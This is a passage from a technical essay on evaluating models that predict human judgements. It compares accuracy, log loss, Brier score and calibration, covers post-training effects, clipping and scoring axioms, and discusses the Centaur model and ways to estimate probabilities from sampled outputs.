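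## Cases where accuracy hides miscalibration

The judge that approves everything is hypothetical, but published results also show models that guess well and give poor probabilities. The clearest numbers come from general classifiers, which sort things like documents or cars into categories rather than predict people's choices. These results show that the measures disagree on real predictions, but not how often they disagree on predictions of human verdicts.

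### Equal accuracy, unequal probabilities

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a small model that makes routine decisions for one organisation, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a letter from a court. For each question, it gives a probability to every option on a list. Most of the test documents are artificial, with correct answers that follow from fixed rules, so this is a general classifier and not a predictor of human verdicts. The researchers compared three ways for the model to score the options:

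| How the model scores an option | Accuracy | Log loss | Geometric-mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 65.5% | 1.181 | 0.307 |
| With summary statistics about the other options | 65.5% | 1.266 | 0.282 |
| After comparing the options with one another | 70.5% | 0.799 | 0.450 |

Adding summary statistics left accuracy unchanged but made log loss worse by 0.085 per question. At that rate, over 100 independent questions, the method without them would assign the full set of correct answers about 5,000 times as much probability. Antunes and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference in log loss, so some of it could be due to chance.

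Another version was trained on real legal documents, using labels from a language model that already did the job. This version agreed with those labels on 91.2% of 9,092 test documents, and a much simpler method based on word frequencies agreed on 90.2%. Their expected calibration errors were further apart, at 0.011 and 0.053 respectively.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a similar result. It compares *base models*, which have only learned to predict the next word of text, with models trained by a method meant to help them cover the range of plausible answers. The method lowered the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy stayed level in ten, rose in three and fell in two, so a reader who saw only the accuracies would think the method had almost no effect.

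### Overconfidence and recalibration that doesn't transfer

Before recalibration, the model that Antunes and colleagues built gave its top guess an average probability of 86.5% on multiple-choice questions, but was right only 67.8% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.188, almost the same as the gap of 0.187 between average confidence and accuracy. With the notation used earlier for bins,

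$$\Big|\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|p_k - \bar{y}_k\big|,$$

and the two sides are equal only if every bin errs in the same direction. The model was therefore overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, which is the kind of error that a single temperature can correct. Temperature scaling brought average confidence down to 69.8% and the calibration error down to 0.033. Accuracy stayed at 67.8%, as it always does under temperature scaling.

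The same temperature made the model's probabilities worse on MASSIVE, a public set of short sentences that a classifier sorts by what the speaker wants. The researchers had fitted the temperature on artificial documents. With four options to choose from, the model was right on 95.6% of the MASSIVE sentences, so high confidence was justified. The temperature lowered that confidence, and the log loss rose from 0.123 to 0.232. Assigning 95.6% to the model's top choice on every sentence and splitting the rest equally among the other three would have scored about 0.229, slightly better than the model's adjusted probabilities.

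In the worked case, a temperature of about 3.9 turns the overconfident predictor's 0.99 into 0.765, which halves its log loss on the usual mixture of items. If the next batch contains only clear items, of which reviewers approve 98%, the same temperature raises the log loss from 0.102 to 0.291. A temperature fitted on one mixture of clear and contested items can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the reviewers haven't changed.

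Recalibration can also fail on a new sample of similar questions. On the yes-or-no questions in the artificial data, it raised the calibration error from 0.012 to 0.030. The model got nearly all of these easy questions right, which left few mistakes to fit a temperature to. If a model gets every held-out question right, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so fitting would push every probability towards 0 or 1. Antunes and colleagues set a lower limit on the temperature to prevent this. A tester with a small set of nearly unanimous verdicts should probably do the same.

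### Reversed rankings

A more accurate model can have a much worse log loss. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared two general classifiers on a data set of 1,728 cars in four classes. A decision tree, which applies a series of tests to each car, had an accuracy of 91.67% and a log loss of 3.0035. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees, had an accuracy of 90.39% and a log loss of 0.3350.

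A tester can tell from these numbers alone that the tree is badly calibrated. If a predictor with error rate $e$ on $K$ options has a perfectly calibrated distribution, its log loss $L$ satisfies

$$L \;\le\; -(1-e)\ln(1-e) - e\ln e + e\ln(K-1),$$

which information theorists know as Fano's inequality. The limit corresponds to a predictor that is equally confident about every item and has no idea which of the other options is right when its guess is wrong. It is 0.38 for the tree and 0.42 for the forest. The tree's log loss is about eight times its limit. The forest is within its own, though this doesn't prove that it is well calibrated. In the worked case, the limit for two options is 0.545 at an accuracy of 76.5%, and the overconfident predictor's loss of 1.090 is well above it.

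Dividing the tree's log loss of 3.0035 by its error rate gives a penalty of about 36.0 per mistake. That is the penalty for a probability of $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, which some common software substitutes for zero to avoid an infinite loss. The tree almost certainly gave its top guess a probability of one every time, in which case its log loss is its error rate multiplied by a constant set in the software. If the software had used 0.001 instead, the log loss would have been about 0.58.

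Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues correctly conclude that the tree was extremely overconfident when it made mistakes, but this doesn't show that the forest had learned much more about cars. If the tree had given its top guess a probability of 91.67% every time and divided the remainder equally among the other options, its log loss would have been 0.38, close to the forest's. If it had instead given more of the remainder to the options that were most often correct when its top guess was wrong, it might even have beaten the forest. Someone choosing between the two should recalibrate both on held-out data before comparing them.

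The same pattern appeared in models that predict people's income bracket from census data. The two models had similar accuracy, but the tree's log loss was again much worse. This too is a test of general classifiers, because income is a fact about a person and not a choice or a judgement.

### Predictions that make people too rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two gambles a person would take, using 9,831 problems each answered by at least 15 people. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The predicted probability that a person would choose a gamble was the share of a model's answers that chose it.

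With reasoning, the models predicted that people would nearly always maximise their expected winnings. The reported errors imply that GPT-4o picked the gamble with the higher expected value on about 97% of problems, whereas most people preferred that gamble on only about 74%.

The table shows how well the predicted probabilities matched the share of people who chose each gamble. The squared error here ranks predictors in the same order as the Brier score if every problem has the same weight.

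| Model | Correlation, direct | Correlation, with reasoning | Squared error, direct | Squared error, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.199 | 0.164 |

Reasoning improved the correlation for all four models but made the squared error worse for three. A likely cause is that the reasoned predictions were all 0% or 100%. When the researchers repeated the reasoned questions on a sample of 1,000 problems, the answers never varied, so they collected one answer per problem from then on. GPT-4o, the only model whose squared error fell, already had all-or-nothing direct predictions because the researchers had also collected only one direct answer per problem for it.

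The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this false certainty cost. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across problems, of the share of people who chose a given gamble, and let $r$ be the correlation in the table. If predictions are all-or-nothing and both gambles come up about equally often, the squared error is approximately

$$s^2 - rs + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Solving for $s$ with the predictions made after reasoning gives 0.21 to 0.23 for every model, including Claude 3 Opus, which answered only with reasoning. Predicting 50% on every problem would give a squared error of $s^2$, or about 0.05, which is less than half the lowest squared error in the table.

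GPT-4o's reasoned predictions have a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, whereas a constant prediction of 50% contains no information about the gambles. By the same arithmetic, replacing each of GPT-4o's certainties with a probability of about 64% for the same gamble would cut its squared error from 0.164 to about 0.03. Its predictions were useful for telling which gamble people would prefer, but they greatly overstated how many would prefer it.

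These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. People may also be slow to notice the error. In a second experiment, the models and human participants inferred a person's preferences from that person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the human ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues take this to mean that the models share people's mistaken expectation that others act rationally. If so, judging whether a model's predictions look plausible is a poor substitute for comparing them with real choices.

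### Does post-training narrow predicted responses?

False certainty of this kind might come from *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 45 language models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 data sets. The score is based on the total variation distance between the predicted and observed distributions, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than giving every answer equal probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

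The tests included 13 pairs of a base model and a version of it that had gone through *instruction tuning*, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and disappeared when the entropy of people's answers reached about 80% of its maximum, which for two options is a split of about 76% to 24%. On more divided questions, the base models scored higher. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.942, but this figure appears to describe averages over groups of questions, and single questions would vary more.

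Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pretraining minimises $D(q\,\|\,p)$, which heavily penalises unwarranted confidence. The usual form of RLHF minimises a divergence with the arguments reversed, and its target distribution favours highly rated answers. A model trained with RLHF is therefore penalised less for concentrating on one answer.

The researchers also estimated that instruction tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' predictions (reducing their entropy), but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably because the models followed the instructions better.

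Hu and colleagues took base models' predictions from the probability of each option's letter, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages in words. Using the method that suited each kind of model was reasonable, but the comparison then mixes the effect of training with the effect of being able to state percentages.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) scored each model by the probability it gave to people's actual responses. Their data set, Psych-201, has about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models had a higher log loss than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it grew with newer models in the Qwen family, from 0.02 for Qwen2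 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Giving the model details about the participant, such as age and education, made almost no difference.

Post-training doesn't always make predictions worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, base models predicted people better by nearly ten to one. Post-trained models did better on one-shot games, on choices between lotteries, and also in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes predictions towards what people should do, which helps when people mostly do that. This is compatible with the gambling results above, because a model can overstate people's rationality and still predict lottery choices better than its base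 model.

The studies differ in how much of a person's behaviour they give the model. Psych-201 provides a transcript of everything the participant has done so far, and the base models' advantage in games appears only after the opening round. SimBench provides no such history, and larger instruction-tuned models beat their base models on it overall. Base models may therefore be better at continuing a record of someone's behaviour, and post-trained models better at answering from a description. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly.

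Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help models predict disagreement among people. In SimBench, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three annotation tasks. The kind of reasoning that models learn from tasks with checkable answers made predictions of disagreement worse, but asking ordinary assistant models to think step by step made them better. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for tracking how many people get something wrong.

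*Spectrum Tuning* found that instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. So there is good evidence that post-training often makes probabilities worse, but how much worse depends on the task and on how the tester obtains the probabilities.

### Scoring soft and hard labels

Tests of how well models predict disagreement among annotators have moved away from accuracy-like measures. Leonardelli and colleagues recount that the second LeWiDi contest combined cross-entropy on "soft" labels, which are the distribution of annotators' labels, with F1 on single "hard" labels. The 2025 contest dropped the hard-label score. This removes the reward for predicting only the majority label, but also a comparison that could show whether a system chooses the wrong labels or assigns the wrong probabilities.

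The Manhattan distance, one of the replacement measures, also has a weakness. It adds up the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, so it is twice the total variation distance and has the same bias when there are few annotators. Suppose 90% of people would approve an item and four annotators judge it. There is a 66% chance that all four approve, so the prediction with the lowest expected distance is 100% rather than 90%. On such items, a contest meant to reward accurate predictions of disagreement would favor a system that predicts no disagreement.

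### When accuracy and log loss agree

Accuracy and log loss often agree. Both improved, for instance, when Antunes and colleagues let their model compare the options with one another.

Log loss and accuracy should agree when two predictors are well calibrated and one separates items more finely. Under any proper score, including accuracy, a truthful predictor's expected penalty is concave in the approval rate, so splitting a group of items into subgroups with different approval rates can't raise the average penalty. Such a split always lowers log loss, and it either raises accuracy or leaves it unchanged. Accuracy is unchanged if every subgroup keeps the same top guess, as in the move from the base-rate predictor to the true-rate predictor.

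Accuracy can also help to explain why log loss got worse after post-training. If post-training had only made models more certain of the same guesses, accuracy would have stayed the same. Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments where people chose from a fixed set of options, and found that accuracy fell too. They correctly conclude that narrower predictions can't be the only cause. Temperature scaling alone would not repair these models, because it doesn't change their guesses. Further training on human behaviour might, since Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in such experiments, predicted new tasks better than its base model did.

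A model's accuracy and log-likelihood can both fall without the model losing information about people. The slightly wrong predictor scores lower on both measures than the true-rate predictor, but Platt scaling converts it into the true-rate predictor.

A disagreement between accuracy and log loss does not prove that a predictor is miscalibrated. Suppose reviewers approve half of all items. Predictor A gives half of the items a 75% chance of approval and the rest a 25% chance. Predictor B gives a quarter of the items a 98% chance, another quarter 2%, and the remainder 50%. Both can be perfectly calibrated on the same items. A has the higher accuracy, 75% against 74%, but B has the lower log loss, 0.40 against 0.56, because it identifies the items on which reviewers nearly all agree.

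## Objections to the log-likelihood

Predictor B's near-certain predictions would have greatly worsened its log loss if reviewers had disagreed more than it predicted, and some researchers think log loss penalizes such errors too heavily. Others find log loss hard to interpret, doubt that it tests what they want from a model of people, or can't compute it for the models they use.

### Errors near zero

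A predictor's log loss is infinite if it gives a probability of zero to even one verdict that occurs, and very small probabilities can also raise the loss sharply. Suppose a software fault makes the true-rate predictor give a probability of $10^{-15}$ to what happens on one verdict in every 1,000. Each of those verdicts has a penalty of 34.5, which adds about 0.035 to the average. The gap between the true-rate and slightly wrong predictors is only 0.010, so the fault would make the true-rate predictor score worse than the slightly wrong one.

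The economist Reinhard Selten preferred the quadratic score, which ranks predictors exactly as the Brier score does. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, based the case on a property called neutrality, which Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, summarises. If $d(p, q)$ is the extra expected penalty for stating $p$ when $q$ is true, a neutral score satisfies

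$$d(p, q) = d(q, p).$$

Selten proved that the quadratic score is the only one that does. Savage had already shown in 1971 that, with two options, it is the only score with symmetric losses.

Log loss can penalize two theories very unequally for being wrong. Suppose one theory predicts that reviewers always approve clear items and another predicts that they approve 99% of them. Predicting 100% when the true rate is 99% gives an infinite expected log loss, while predicting 99% when the true rate is 100% adds only 0.01 per verdict. The expected Brier score rises by 0.0001 per verdict in both cases, which seems fairer if nobody knows which theory is true.

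The asymmetry is nevertheless defensible, because a single rejection refutes the 100% theory, while 100 approvals in a row are only 2.7 times as likely under it as under the 99% theory. Bickel notes that the log score is the only one consistent with using Bayes' theorem to update the weight given to different forecasters. Under that updating, a forecaster who called an event impossible loses all weight if it happens.

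Extreme probabilities are rarely justified when predicting people's choices. Reviewers misread items and click the wrong button, so no model should put the chance of a rejection at one in a quadrillion. But a comparison by log-likelihood can then depend on how two models handle these slips instead of how well they predict judgement. A tester can check for this by reporting how much of each model's loss comes from the few verdicts it predicted worst.

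The logarithm is the only proper local score for three or more options, so anyone who wants such a score must accept the infinite penalty. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this result holds even without the usual assumption that the score is smooth.

In practice, log and quadratic scores often give similar rankings. Bickel rescored five years of a Stanford exam on which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlation between the students' total log and quadratic scores was 0.991. It was lower in two experiments from 1970, at 0.864 for forecasts of stock prices and 0.876 for forecasts of the weather. The exam used log scoring, so the students had a reason to avoid probabilities near zero, which may explain some of the difference. The two scores could disagree more about predictors that were not trained or warned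 to avoid such probabilities.

### What clipping does

Software often prevents infinite penalties by *clipping*, which replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor. An example from d'Eon and colleagues shows why this can help. Of 100 people choosing among three actions, 1 takes the first, 19 the second and 80 the third. One model predicts probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, which is nearly right. Another predicts 0, 1 and 0. Both have an infinite log loss because both assign the first action a probability of 0.

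With a floor of 0.001, the good model's loss is 0.55 and the bad model's is 5.60. With a floor of $10^{-15}$, the losses are 0.83 and 27.98. Clipping restores the right order but, as with the decision tree that classified cars, the size of the losses depends on the floor, which has nothing to do with either model.

Clipping can also make the score improper. Suppose a program applies a floor of 0.01 only to the probability of the verdict that occurred. On clear items, where the true probability of rejection is 0.02, a predictor that assigns approval a probability of 1 then has a loss of 0 for each approval and 4.61 for each rejection. Its expected loss is $0.02 \times 4.61 = 0.092$, lower than the 0.098 of a predictor that assigns the true probabilities. With a small floor $\varepsilon$, predicting certainty gives a lower expected loss than predicting the true probabilities whenever the rarer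 verdict's true probability $q$ is below about $2.7\varepsilon$. This follows from comparing the expected loss from predicting certainty, $q\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, with the entropy, which for small $q$ is about $q\ln(1/q) + q$.

To fix this, a tester who clips should adjust the other probabilities so that the total is still one. The predictor that claimed certainty then has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and a loss of 0.102, so the true probabilities again have the lower loss. The tester should also use the same floor for every predictor and report it.

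### A perfect fit with a worse score

Log loss can also mislead people who compare results across data sets. In the example from d'Eon and colleagues, six of ten players defect. A model that predicts 60% defection fits perfectly and has a log loss of 0.29. The experimenter then tests the same model on ten new players, and nine of them defect. The model now fits badly, but its log loss improves to 0.24.

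These figures use base-10 logarithms. In natural logarithms they are 0.673 and 0.551, and splitting each into entropy and divergence explains the result:

| Players who defect | Entropy of the choices | Divergence from the model | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.551 |

The second group's choices are so much more uniform that the fall in entropy outweighs the model's error. The Brier score has the same problem, improving from 0.48 to 0.36 in the version that sums over both options.

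d'Eon and colleagues propose five axioms that a loss for models of behaviour should satisfy. They compare a model's predicted distribution with the shares of people who chose each option in one situation. One prediction is clearly better than another if, for every option, its probability is at least as close to the target and on the same side of it, and for some option it is strictly closer. The axioms are:

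- *Sample Pareto-alignment*: on any data set, a clearly better prediction of the observed shares gets a lower loss.
- *Distributional Pareto-alignment*: a clearly better prediction of the true probabilities gets a lower expected loss.
- *Empirical distribution sufficiency*: the loss depends only on the observed shares, and not on the number or order of the observations.
- *Counterfactual Pareto-regularity*: if the prediction stays the same and the observed shares move clearly closer to it, the loss falls.
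- *Zero minimum*: a prediction that matches the observed shares exactly has a loss of zero.

The two alignment axioms require more than propriety. d'Eon and colleagues point out that the textbook argument for likelihood assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Simple behavioural models with a few interpretable parameters are almost always wrong to some extent, so researchers need a loss that ranks wrong models sensibly.

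| Loss | Sample alignment | Distributional alignment | Distribution sufficiency | Counterfactual regularity | Zero minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted error rate | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Manhattan distance | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total negative log-likelihood | no | no | no | no | no |
| Average log loss | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | no | no | yes | no | yes |
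| Brier score | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Squared distance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The squared distance in the bottom row is the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed shares:

$$\sum_y \big(f(y) - \bar\pi(y)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the prediction and $\bar\pi$ is the observed distribution. In the game, the distance is 0 for the first ten players and 0.18 for the next ten, so it increases when the fit gets worse. This distance is the only common loss that satisfies all five axioms, and d'Eon and colleagues recommend it for reporting results.

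No score that averages a separate penalty for each observation can satisfy counterfactual regularity. For a fixed prediction, such an average is a linear function of the observed shares, so it is lowest at an extreme. For example, a prediction of 60% defection gets its best log loss when everyone defects, rather than when 60% do.

These scores are still suitable for training. On any one data set, the Brier score and the squared distance differ by an amount that depends only on the data, so the difference between two models is the same under either measure. The Brier score is also easier to compute, because a program can add up penalties one observation at a time without calculating the shares first. d'Eon and colleagues accept scoring rules for training for these reasons, and object only to using them to report performance.

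The table makes log loss look worse than it is. It fails the alignment axioms because of infinite penalties, as in the example where a good model tied with a bad one. If every prediction is above zero, the problem disappears. The divergence of the prediction from the observed shares is

$$D(\bar\pi\,\|\,f) = \sum_y \left[\bar\pi(y)\ln\frac{\bar\pi(y)}{f(y)} - \bar\pi(y) + f(y)\right],$$

where the two added terms cancel in the sum because both distributions add up to one. Each bracket is zero when $f(y) = \bar\pi(y)$ and grows as either number moves away from the other. The divergence therefore satisfies all five axioms for such predictions. A tester who prefers the log loss can subtract the entropy of the observed verdicts and report what remains, which has the zero point that the log loss lacks.

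Both remedies need many verdicts per item. With only one, the observed share is 0 or 1, so the squared distance is the Brier score and the divergence is the log loss. In the worked case, the true-rate predictor's probabilities are exactly right, but its expected squared distance is about 0.053 with five verdicts per item and about 0.003 with 100.

d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say that their three axioms about interpretation are not well motivated when only one observation per setting is possible, as in forecasting what kind of precipitation will fall. They also say that the alignment axioms are unnecessary for flexible models such as deep neural networks, for which propriety is enough. Most reward models and automated judges are neural networks, and many preference data sets have one verdict per comparison. For those, the argument against log loss has little force.

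### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

A third objection is that a model can have a low log loss and still behave unlike a person when it has to continue from its own choices. Researchers usually have the model predict each choice from the choices that the person has already made, so the log loss does not test this.

The debate has centred on Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including every choice each participant made. The resulting data set, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model's, to minimise the log loss on the participants' responses, excluding the text of the instructions.

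Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar two-stage task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
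| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, the geometric-mean probability given to people's choices was about 0.64 for Centaur, 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the cognitive models designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

Some of these comparisons favour Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person separately. For the task with three slot machines, they took the cognitive model's parameters from a task with two. The model did only slightly better than giving each machine a probability of one third, which would score 1.10.

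A model can also beat the base model and still predict poorly. The logical reasoning items came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment also offered five, giving each answer a probability of one fifth would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues recognised that predicting choices is an easier test than simulating them, so they had Centaur respond to its own earlier choices in three kinds of experiment. In one, which requires players to balance exploring two slot machines against exploiting the better one, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In another, a two-stage task, its simulated players varied in how much they planned ahead, and this variation resembled that among people.

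In the third experiment, participants predicted moves in four economic games. Centaur predicted human moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's moves with 35% accuracy, a pattern that matched the human participants' results. The 64% figure comes only from this social prediction task, so it does not measure Centaur's accuracy in predicting people's choices across Psych-101.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested simulation more closely and got worse results. They illustrate the problem with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often, until the odds swap halfway through. A "repetition model" ignores the payouts and repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability. If a player repeats on 90% of trials, a repetition model set to 90% has a log loss of 0.325, far better than the 0.693 of a coin flip, because it is wrong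 mainly when the player switches machines. But if the model starts at random and runs on its own choices, it never learns which machine is better and picks each one half the time on average, both before and after the odds swap.

Centaur had a related weakness. In this game it predicted choices better than Llama did, but its own play adapted less after the odds switched. Some of its simulated players never changed machines, and others seemed to choose at random. This part of the study shows that one model can predict choices better than another but simulate them worse. It doesn't directly show how Centaur compares with humans, because the choices came from a simple learning model rather than from people.

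The other two tasks used human data. In the exploration task, Centaur predicted choices about as well as a cognitive model, but in simulation it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. This is consistent with the earlier result that Centaur and people earn similar amounts, since different patterns of choice can earn the same total. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted and simulated choices better than Centaur did. Centaur too often kept using a sorting rule after it had changed, and too often abandoned a rule that still worked.

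Log loss is not blind to these failures in principle. If $P$ is the distribution of whole sequences of choices that people produce and $Q$ is the model's, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P\big[D(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)\big],$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the probabilities for choice $t$ given the choices so far. A model with the right probability after every possible history would therefore simulate people perfectly. The trouble is that small errors add up. A result called Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability of any event differs between people and the model by at most $\sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. To keep that difference below ten percentage points over 100 choices, the model's log loss can exceed the lowest possible value by only 0.0002 per choice. An excess of 0.01 per choice, which looks tiny in a table of results, guarantees almost nothing.

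A tester who wants a model to stand in for someone over a whole interaction, such as a judge who asks questions during a debate, has to run simulations and compare them with human data. Simulations aren't needed to test whether the model can predict if a reviewer will approve the next item, because log loss on real verdicts measures that directly.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining the mental processes behind it. They argue that a model of this type could learn almost any regular pattern, including patterns that no theory of human memory would allow. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for forecasting verdicts. Still, testers have less reason to trust a model on unfamiliar items if it doesn't explain why people judge as they do.

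### Models that give no probabilities

Many language models are available only through a company's servers, which may return text without probabilities. Even when the servers do return probabilities, a tester has to turn them into a distribution over verdicts.

A language model gives a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose the tokens for "approve" and "reject" have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not valid answers. *Renormalising* divides each answer's probability by their total, here 0.80, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the total is $m$, then

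$$\text{loss without renormalising} = \text{loss after renormalising} - \ln m.$$

In this example, the model pays an extra 0.22 per verdict for probability it gave to invalid answers.

Computing probabilities over different sets of answers can distort comparisons between models. Namazova and colleagues computed language models' probabilities over the full vocabulary but cognitive models' probabilities over only the valid answers, which puts the language models at a disadvantage. This could also exaggerate the benefit of training on human choices, because that training also teaches a model the answer format. If Llama had put 13% of its probability on invalid answers, that alone would account for a gap of 0.14 between it and Centaur. The true share is probably much smaller, because Psych-101 transcripts contain many earlier answers in the right format.

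Renormalising can introduce its own errors. If $m$ is close to zero, the result describes how the model would answer in a situation that almost never arises, perhaps because it would normally begin with an explanation. The model may also split its probability between several ways of writing the same answer. When answers take several tokens, Binz and colleagues add up the log-probabilities within each response, which gives the correct score for that exact wording but leaves out other wordings with the same meaning.

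If the server returns only text, a tester can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) did this with five general language models, using 150 calls for each of 300 decisions in the two-stage task. The models were given information about the task and its rewards, and their estimated log losses were 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's published figure of 0.51.

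Da Pelo and colleagues warn against reading this as a like-for-like comparison, and there are stronger reasons for caution than the sampling error. They set the temperature to zero, which should make a model return its most probable answer every time. The answers still varied because of imperfections in how the servers ran the models, so the frequency of each answer need not match the probability the model assigned to it. To estimate those probabilities, a tester should sample at a temperature of 1 and turn off any setting that excludes unlikely tokens. The material available to the models also included information about the current trial's reward, which people don't learn until after they choose. When the researchers removed that information, the loss rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for another, close to the loss for a coin flip.

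Sampling correctly still leaves some error. If a verdict has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $K$ samples is $(1-p)^K$, and the estimated loss is infinite when this happens. For a rejection of a clear item in the worked case, where $p = 0.02$, the chance is 67% with 20 samples and 5% with 150. Adding one imaginary sample of each answer keeps the loss finite but pulls the estimated probabilities towards equality.

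The estimated loss is also too high on average even when the verdict appears often in the samples, because underestimating a probability raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. On contested items, using 20 samples inflates the true-rate predictor's loss by about 0.025, which is more than the 0.020 gap between its loss and the slightly wrong predictor's. The bias largely cancels when the tester draws the same number of samples from both predictors, but not when one of them reports exact probabilities.

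van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, offer a way to remove the bias. The tester keeps asking until the model gives the same verdict as the person. If this takes $k$ calls, the estimated loss is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1},$$

or zero if the first call matches. The term $1/j$ enters the sum only if the first $j$ calls all fail to match, which has probability $(1-p)^j$. The expected estimate is therefore

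$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^j}{j} = -\ln p,$$

which is exactly the log loss.

The method uses few calls on easy verdicts and many on surprising ones. For the true-rate predictor, it needs an average of two calls per verdict. A single run adds a standard error of about 0.018 to the average loss over 1,000 verdicts, but repeating the process ten times reduces this to about 0.006. If the model never gives the person's verdict, the calls never end, so the tester needs to set a limit. This limit acts much like the floor used in clipping.

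A tester can use less computation by asking the model for a percentage, as Hu and colleagues did with instruction-tuned models in SimBench. That percentage can differ from the share of times the model would give that answer, so the two methods in effect test different predictors. A tester should score whichever one people will use, and can recalibrate it on held-out verdicts if its probabilities are consistently too extreme.

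## Human disagreement and the best score possible

An accuracy of 55% would be very good for daily stock movements and very poor for the positions of planets, as Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). To interpret a score, a tester has to know the best possible score. When a model predicts human verdicts, the best possible score depends on how much people disagree.

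On an item with true probabilities $q$, no guess can be right more often than the most common verdict occurs, and no prediction can have an expected log loss below the entropy of $q$. Averaging over items gives the best possible accuracy $A^*$ and the lowest possible log loss $L^*$:

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y q(y)\big], \qquad L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[H(q)\big]$$

In the worked case, $A^*$ is the average of 0.98 and 0.55, or 76.5%, and $L^*$ is the average of 0.098 and 0.688, or 0.393. Disagreement also keeps the Brier score at or above 0.134 and the AUC at or below 0.80. The true-rate predictor reaches all four limits. Calibration error can still be zero however much people disagree.

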